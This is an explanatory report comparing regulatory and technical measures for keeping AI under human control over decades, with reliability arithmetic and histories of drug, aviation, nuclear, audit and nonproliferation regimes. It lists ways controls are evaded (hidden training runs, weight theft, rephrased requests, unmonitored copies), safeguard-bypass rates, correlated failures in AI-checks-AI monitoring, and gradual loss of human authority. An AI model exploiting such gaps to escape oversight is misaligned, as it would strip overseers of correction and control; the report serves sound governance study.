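# Keeping Control of AI for the Very Long Term: Regulatory and Technical Options Compared

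## What does lasting control of AI mean, and how can measures be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems, whether by law, institutions or technical means. A regulator who can refuse a company permission to train a new model has some control, as do an engineer who can shut a model down and two governments that can check each other's promise not to build one. Computer scientists often use the term more narrowly, to mean confining and monitoring a system whose goals may be wrong. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines control in close to the broad sense, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

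People can lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Or people may rely on AI for so many decisions that their control is only formal, which can happen slowly and without any malfunction. Most current proposals deal with the next few years. It is harder to say whether they would still work in 2060 or 2200, which depends partly on the stage of a model's life cycle at which they apply.

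### Where a control can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure training in compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. In post-training, they use further examples, and rewards for good answers, to make the model useful and teach it to refuse some requests.

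Training an AI model produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Usually the developer keeps the file, adds software such as filters and web tools around the model, and lets customers send requests over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

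Before doing either, the developer may use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and finds that governance of this stage appears to be absent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may never be released. These models can still matter a great deal, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives the examples of models that contribute to the training of other frontier models or generate their training data. A law that applies only at release does not cover internal deployment.

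| Place | What a control can do there | How someone gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit who may buy or rent them; have them send signed statements of what they are running (attestation) | Smuggle chips, or make do with fewer |
| Training | Require an authority's permission (licensing) above a set amount of compute (a compute threshold) | Hide the training run, or train on a stronger model's answers |
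| Weights | Guard the file against theft | Steal it once |
| Internal deployment | Give outsiders non-public information so that they can check the developer's claims (an audit) | Keep the use secret |
| Release | Require tests first; delay or forbid publication | Publish from another country |
| Use | Filter requests, watch for misuse, record where outputs came from (provenance tracking), shut the model down | Rephrase the request, or run a copy elsewhere |

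Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, that these models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them without monitoring. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. So if a control works only on the developer's own service, a model of similar ability may be available without that control in about a year.

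Controls at the chip and training stages have an advantage here, since few organisations can assemble the hardware for a frontier model. That advantage is shrinking somewhat. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, lets others copy much of a model's ability cheaply, and some developers can now train across many sites instead of at one large one.

### Years, decades, centuries

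For up to about ten years, the main companies, training methods and responsible officials stay roughly the same. Over that period, a rule based on a specific amount of compute can work well, and so can a filter that engineers patch every week.

All of these change over decades. A compute threshold that makes sense now may catch the wrong models in twenty years, so a measure meant to last that long needs an institution with the authority and competence to rewrite it. A treaty, by contrast, may do nothing this year because the parties are still negotiating, but do a great deal in 2070.

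Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, suggest about 100 years after a decision as the point where the "far future" begins. Beyond it one cannot take for granted that the agency, the company or even the state behind a measure still exists. Regulators of nuclear waste have had to put a number on this problem. *Appendix C to Part 191* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency on burying spent nuclear fuel. Under it, planners must assume that active institutional controls prevent no releases of radioactivity after the first 100 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same limit for low-level waste in the NRC's *Institutional requirements*. The number did not come from a measurement: when the NRC wrote the rule, it listed the period among its more judgemental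 assumptions. (In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a major update of its disposal rules, so details may change.)

The regulators don't count on guards and inspectors after a century, so they rely on measures that need little or no upkeep. Under the low-level waste rules in the eCFR, operators must design sites that need as little active maintenance as practicable. Waste in the most hazardous class must be either buried deep or protected by barriers that can stop an accidental intruder for at least 500 years.

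AI has few obvious counterparts to those barriers. Almost every measure in the table above is active in the regulators' sense, because somebody has to keep inspecting, patching and paying. Waste also becomes less radioactive over time, while AI systems have been getting more capable. If a century is a cautious limit for guarding a waste site, it seems generous for most AI controls.

### Five tests

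Five properties make it possible to compare measures as different as a treaty and a filter.

Reach is the extent to which a measure binds people who do not want to comply. A voluntary commitment by the three most careful companies may be sincere but still have almost no reach.

Durability is how long a measure keeps working as technology, politics and incentives change. Correctability is how easily people can change or end it if it proves mistaken. The two often conflict because a rule that is hard to repeal is usually also hard to correct. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the underlying difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. Governments do best to anticipate a technology's effects before shaping it becomes expensive and slow, but this is hard to do. Early rules for AI therefore rest partly on guesses, some of which will be wrong.

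Resistance to abuse is how hard it is for the people who operate a control to misuse it. A system that can find and switch off every large computing site would help stop a dangerous training run, but it would also help a government cripple a rival or silence critics. At the extreme, it could contribute to lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change.

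The last test is a measure's drawbacks, which can include expense, delay, less openness and privacy, and more concentrated power. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, which is often performance. Their example is a proposal to build only AI of 2010 standard, which would be perfectly safe but which hardly anyone would obey, because the benefits of better systems are so large. Serious drawbacks therefore reduce a measure's reach. Drawbacks can also differ sharply within a single measure. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reporting test scores for internal models would burden companies little, because they already publish such scores at release, whereas describing what the models do day to day could expose trade secrets.

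### How small yearly risks add up

Durability is the test best suited to calculation. Suppose a control has the same probability *p* of failing each year, and nobody restores it after a failure. Its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a yearly risk of 1%, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
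|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A control with a 90% chance of lasting a decade is more likely than not to fail within a century, even if it looks solid to the people who set it up. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk of failure has to be about 0.01%, or one failure in roughly 9,500 years.

No track record could establish a figure like that. After *n* years without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing a risk under 0.01% by experience alone would therefore take about 30,000 years without a failure. The case for a very durable control has to rest on understanding how it works and what could break it.

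Assuming a constant risk can mislead in both directions, because over very long periods whether the risk rises or falls matters more than its starting level. A control whose yearly risk starts at 0.1% but doubles every ten years has about a 65% chance of surviving fifty years and practically none of surviving a hundred. A control whose yearly risk starts at 1%, ten times higher, but halves every ten years has about an 86% chance of surviving a century. Its chance of surviving a millennium is nearly the same, because almost all the danger comes early.

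Risk is also not always best measured per year, because it can depend on the number of attempts to bypass a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that sophisticated attackers could bypass models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. At that rate, attackers would often bypass the safeguards of a public service that receives many attempts a day.

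### What a second control adds

The usual remedy for an unreliable control is to add others, a strategy engineers call defence-in-depth. Dung and Mai show that how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the probability is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

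Real controls fall somewhere between. Take two that each fail in 1% of years. If they are independent, both fail in the same year with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the pair has a 99% chance of lasting a century. To allow for shared causes, the NRC's handbook for analysing reactor events describes a simple "beta factor" model. It splits each component's failure probability *Q* into a part (1 − β)*Q* that strikes the component alone and a part β*Q* that strikes every component at once. With *Q* at 1% and β at one tenth, the yearly probability of losing both controls is

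β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

Survival over a century drops from 99% to about 90%. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause, so adding more controls that are vulnerable to the same cause would barely help, even with ten in total.

For AI nobody knows what β is, and one tenth may be too low. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that nuclear engineers insist on independent layers because layers can fail together, but that AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors, with probabilities that are harder to estimate. Some evidence suggests that AI systems' failures overlap a lot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 different models, produce 48 versions of the same program, and the versions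 shared many failures. The same paper cites a finding that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens any plan in which one AI checks another.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. They found that the three cheapest techniques, which train a model on feedback from people, another AI or a weaker model, share almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis is exploratory and involved no experiments, but they give a plausible explanation, which is that all three techniques build on the same standard way of training models. Mixing legal, human and hardware controls should reduce the overlap, but will not remove it if one government funds them all and can cancel them all in the same budget.

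The figures for paired controls also assume that when one control fails alone, someone notices and restores it before the next year begins. Without any repair, two independent controls, each with a 1% yearly risk of failure, have only about a 60% chance of keeping at least one working throughout a century. If repair takes ten years on average, the chance is about 87%, and if it takes a month, 99.8%. However, fast repair of single failures does not prevent shared ones, so with β at one tenth the chance still cannot exceed about 90%.

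People can't repair a failure until they detect it. The NRC handbook notes that operators can recover more readily when a continuously running machine fails, because they notice at once, as with a noisy leak in an air line. Equipment on standby can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out. A filter that handles requests all day is like the running machine, but an emergency shutdown procedure that no one has tried for fifteen years is like the standby equipment, and regular drills are the way to find out whether it still works.

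Finally, the arithmetic counts the loss of both controls as permanent failure, which is sometimes too pessimistic. If both controls lapse for a month and nothing happens, people can restore them. But if someone steals or publishes a model's weights during that month, restoring the controls does not retrieve the copies.

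## What wears controls out?

How likely a control is to fail in a given year depends on what is wearing it down. Five causes stand out for AI. A given capability takes less computing power each year, trailing developers catch up with leading ones, governments repeal or postpone rules, and the cryptography behind records and devices stops being secure. People may also hand over so many decisions to AI that their authority becomes a formality. Researchers have measured how fast computing requirements fall and capabilities spread, but only roughly. Repealed rules and weakened cryptography have been documented, but nobody has a reliable yearly rate for either. The slow loss of real authority is still mostly conjecture.

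### The same capability gets cheaper

A compute threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it counts what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, which let them reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a worrying capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after five years the same capability takes

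10^26 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations.

The threshold is now 243 times too high to catch it. Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, alongside the threefold gain from algorithms. Together, the two gains cut the cost of training about 3.9-fold a year, or 900-fold in five years, so a training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $110,000.

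Threefold may be too low. It was the usual figure from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and it appears in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But in February 2026 Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

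| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^17 |

The bottom right figure is about as much computation as a single H100, a common AI chip, can do in five minutes, so a rate anywhere near fiftyfold probably could not continue for five years.

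The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models outgrow the standard tests so quickly that no one can follow one test for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and called its own method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That is the quantity that matters for a threshold, but the 60-fold result depends on subjective weights. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that all give figures near three- or fourfold. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured the price of running models rather than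 the compute used to train them, so the three agree less than they seem to.

Thresholds may also wear out more slowly than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and an international cap on training runs would make its own threshold wear out more slowly. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude.

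Another gap in thresholds is that they count only the operations used in training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from compute used after training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A rule based on training compute would have ranked GPT-5 as the less important model. This trend may not last, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

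Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold every year. The rule then still covers models with the original capability, but it also reaches more small companies and university groups as more people can afford such training runs. The alternative is to regulate the largest AI companies instead of individual models.

### Trailing developers catch up

A control that binds only the leading developers lasts only as long as their lead. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of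 seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures may already be out of date. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so the comparison probably favors its model.

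Trailing developers do this with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation makes up some of the difference. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute.

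SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. If so, the latest lag of four months reflects the point in the cycle as much as the long-term trend. That figure also covers only publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released, so open-weight developers are more than four months behind the true frontier.

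Still, four months is a very short time for a control to last. If a leading company blocks some dangerous use of its new model, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before people can download a similar model. Ordinary use is also shifting to open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. If that is even half right, leading developers' monitoring of their own services will miss a large share of what people do with AI, although the most dangerous new capabilities should still appear in frontier models first.

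### Governments repeal and postpone rules

President Biden signed the executive order with the 10^26 reporting threshold on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about fourfold in that time, so the threshold was still useful when Trump revoked the order. Executive orders are easy to undo because a new president can cancel them with a signature.

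Statutes are harder to undo, but legislators can postpone them. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force six days before the first date. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). There was a practical argument for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But developers have now seen that a deadline in the Act can move at the last moment, which gives them less reason to prepare early for the next one.

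Two cases are too few to estimate a yearly risk, but even a modest one would add up. If a country changes government every five years and each new government has a one in five chance of repealing a rule, the rule has about a 1% chance of lasting a century.

This makes the erosion of compute thresholds harder to fix. If a legislature writes the threshold into law, it has to reopen the law every few years, and each time opponents get a chance to weaken the rest of it. The legislature can instead let an agency set the threshold, but then the rule depends on the agency's competence and its independence from the companies it regulates.

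Agencies tend to last. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) points out that institutions are difficult to change once they exist and that early choices constrain later ones. However, an agency can keep its name and legal duties long after losing the people who could do the work. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how that might happen without anyone deciding on it. Each crisis pulls analysts from prevention to emergency work, and specialists leave when their long-term projects keep getting interrupted. This seems plausible, but the paper gives no staffing figures to support it.

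### Cryptography ages

Many technical controls depend on digital signatures. A device or company signs a message with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who wanted to forge a signature would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe would take too long to be practical. If they are wrong, attackers could forge a chip's attestation of what it is running or a record of where an output came from.

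In late 2026 AI models gave experts reason to doubt existing cryptography. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for codemaking and codebreaking, urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) added that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies are moving up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

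Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious this is. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had issued one statement by 4 December, which named no algorithms. The NSA's guidance tells organisations to find and remove several common methods, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that it does not say anyone has broken them.

Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. On 30 November, however, Anthropic published a separate, new theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics underlying two of those standards. Outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack poses no practical danger, because it needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the smallest versions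 of the standards. CIRG expects improved versions of the attack soon, but it recommends continuing the move to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort.

In controls meant to last decades, secrets and signatures fail in different ways. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can, and nobody can make a secret private again after that. If a developer signs its safety test records in 2026 and someone breaks the signature scheme in 2045, a forger can then produce false records dated 2026, and an investigator in 2050 cannot tell them from the real ones by the signature alone. An archivist can prevent this by adding a new signature and a trusted timestamp, using a stronger scheme, before the old one breaks. The archivist must do this before every break for as long as the records matter, and missing one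 deadline puts all the older records in doubt.

Devices are a harder problem. The NSA says that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components a device uses to check its own software, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If so, the owner must replace the hardware. A chip or sensor that sends data to treaty inspectors could therefore stop being credible while it still works. Large-scale replacement is slow even when a government orders it. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2031 to move signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish everything. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 for the whole transition.

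CIRG advises building systems that let engineers swap algorithms quickly, and combining two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Even so, advances in AI could weaken both schemes at once. In a single week, the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in some older cryptography and a theoretical weakness in part of its replacement. But CIRG found that Anthropic's results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may offer attackers fewer openings.

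### People stop using the control they have

A law can stay in force and a shutdown mechanism can still work while nobody is able or willing to use them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control in this way without any AI system rebelling. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Elections and property rights would continue but give people less power. Losing influence over one institution would also weaken people's influence over others, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their money to obtain laws that suited them.

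Sahoo applies the argument to governments' attention. AI systems that select information for its emotional pull make visible crises seem more urgent than slow structural problems. Officials move money and staff to the crises. Human deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay, so they delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, they lose the expertise to challenge its recommendations, which makes further delegation look sensible. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values people gave them years earlier, even if the public's values have changed.

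In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. These dates come from a mathematical model, not from observations of any government, and are not forecasts. The model also builds in much of its conclusion by assuming that institutions below a critical level of capacity will not pay to rebuild it. Real governments have sometimes rebuilt lost expertise after a war or a financial crash. Sahoo's proposed remedies, which do not depend on the dates, include protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over certain major decisions themselves, even when that is slower.

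The broader argument is also open to objections. Ministers rely on civil servants, and pilots on autopilots, without losing the power to overrule them. Delegation becomes a loss of control only when taking a decision back would have consequences no one will accept. People with capable AI advisers could also ask to be warned about this loss of control, and voters and owners would still have the legal power to act on those warnings. This objection is strong if the advisers are honest and people can act together, but weaker under competition, where a company or country that insists on slow human decisions may fall behind one that does not.

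Agencies could get better evidence by recording how often officials overrule AI recommendations and testing whether staff can still do the work with the system switched off. The tests would be more informative, because a fall in overruling might only reflect better recommendations.

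## How have controls on other technologies held up over decades?

Nobody has controlled advanced AI for long enough to measure how the controls weaken over time. The closest evidence comes from six things governments have controlled for between 24 and 120 years: medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors, company accounts, nuclear weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All six regimes still exist, but enforcement in most of them weakened at some point, and it usually took a disaster or an outsider to expose the problem.

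### Medicines

Under the first US federal drug law, passed in 1906, officials had to prove that a label was false after the product was already on sale. A bill to replace the law stalled in Congress from 1933 until a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). The 1938 act required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but they could still sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act in time.

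The next expansion followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market using the agency's existing powers, but the scandal still led Congress to pass a stronger law in 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval. According to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the agency also had to reassess every drug introduced since 1938. Both times, legislators had been working on reform for years but had enough votes to pass it only after a disaster.

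Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after the 1962 law passed. Peltzman's model of the drug market predicted about 41 a year without the law. He estimated that the law's net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. That estimate leaves out any gain in safety, and the model rests on only 15 years of data. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which Peltzman attributes to market conditions.

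Slow drug approval also did harm. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) puts the median review at 26.6 months before the fees and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. On those figures, the slower reviews did more harm than good, although the FDA now depends partly on money from the companies it regulates.

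The 1962 law is still in force, but the FDA has changed how much evidence it requires. For decades the agency took the law to require at least two rigorous studies. It began making more exceptions in the 1990s, and Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that roughly 60% of recent first-of-a-kind drugs were approved on the basis of one. In February 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary announced in a medical journal that one study would be the default. Makary resigned in May. *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026) notes that the agency never issued a formal rule or guidance, so a successor could easily reverse the change.

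This may not count as decay. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for about 20 years, told the Associated Press that the scientific case for relying on one study was sound. Still, anyone who judged the regime's durability by the statute's age would have missed the change.

### Aircraft

The US government has certified aircraft since the 1920s, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1958. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that a passenger's worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification is only part of the reason, along with better engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation.

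The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. In 2005 it expanded this system by letting companies select and supervise those employees. The arrangement saves money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but it puts them under pressure from their employer.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed how aviation safety controls could fail. The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. But after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep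 flying. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

The regime then corrected itself. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months, Congress tightened the rules on delegation, and FAA inspectors took over the final sign-off of each new MAX. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of those sign-offs.

### Nuclear power

Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. This dual role created an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Congress split the agency and gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

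The safety record since then is good. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, but nobody is known to have died of radiation from an accident at a US commercial power reactor. Construction fared much worse. Utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 reactors, and the NRC authorised no new ones between 1978 and 2012. The two it then approved at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

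People still disagree about how much of this is the NRC's fault. Orders had mostly stopped before Three Mile Island as interest rates rose and demand for electricity slowed, and Vogtle's builders made many mistakes. But requirements that changed during construction certainly added to costs. Some of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal plants. Air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, and the NRC's safety record does not include those deaths.

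Separating the regulator from the promoter did not end the pressure either. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

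### Company accounts

Audit is the least physical of the six cases and so, in that respect, the most like AI. Investors cannot check a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on an auditor, whom the company pays. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the energy company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts. The big audit firms reviewed one another at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a passing grade a month after the collapse.

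In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB has also had problems with capture. KPMG recruited PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and it paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019.

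The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. This does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong (PCAOB, 2026). For the four largest firms, the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Across all firms, it fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

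The latest fall may not be good news. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, calculates that the existing trend would have put the four firms at 14% to 17%. The odds of so large a one-year drop by chance are about one in 14,000. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and the House had voted to abolish it. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation.

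Other evidence on whether oversight has weakened is mixed. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) reports that Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors also still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, and 66% of those in a separate programme for brokerages, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But enforcement dropped. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair left in July and five afterwards.

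A deficiency rate can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors become more lenient. At present, outsiders may not learn which has happened until another large company collapses. They could find out sooner if a separate body re-inspected a random sample of the same audits.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members, and all but five of them have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American security guarantees and the difficulty of making a bomb also limited the spread, and nobody can say how much the treaty contributed.

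The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' civilian nuclear sites. Before 1991 its inspectors mostly checked that the material a government had declared was still where it should be, and Iraq passed these checks. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the site the IAEA had been visiting.

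The agency then began to look for what governments had not declared. Its inspectors now take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, and use satellite images and tips from intelligence services. A 1997 agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them more information and access to more places at short notice. Over 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

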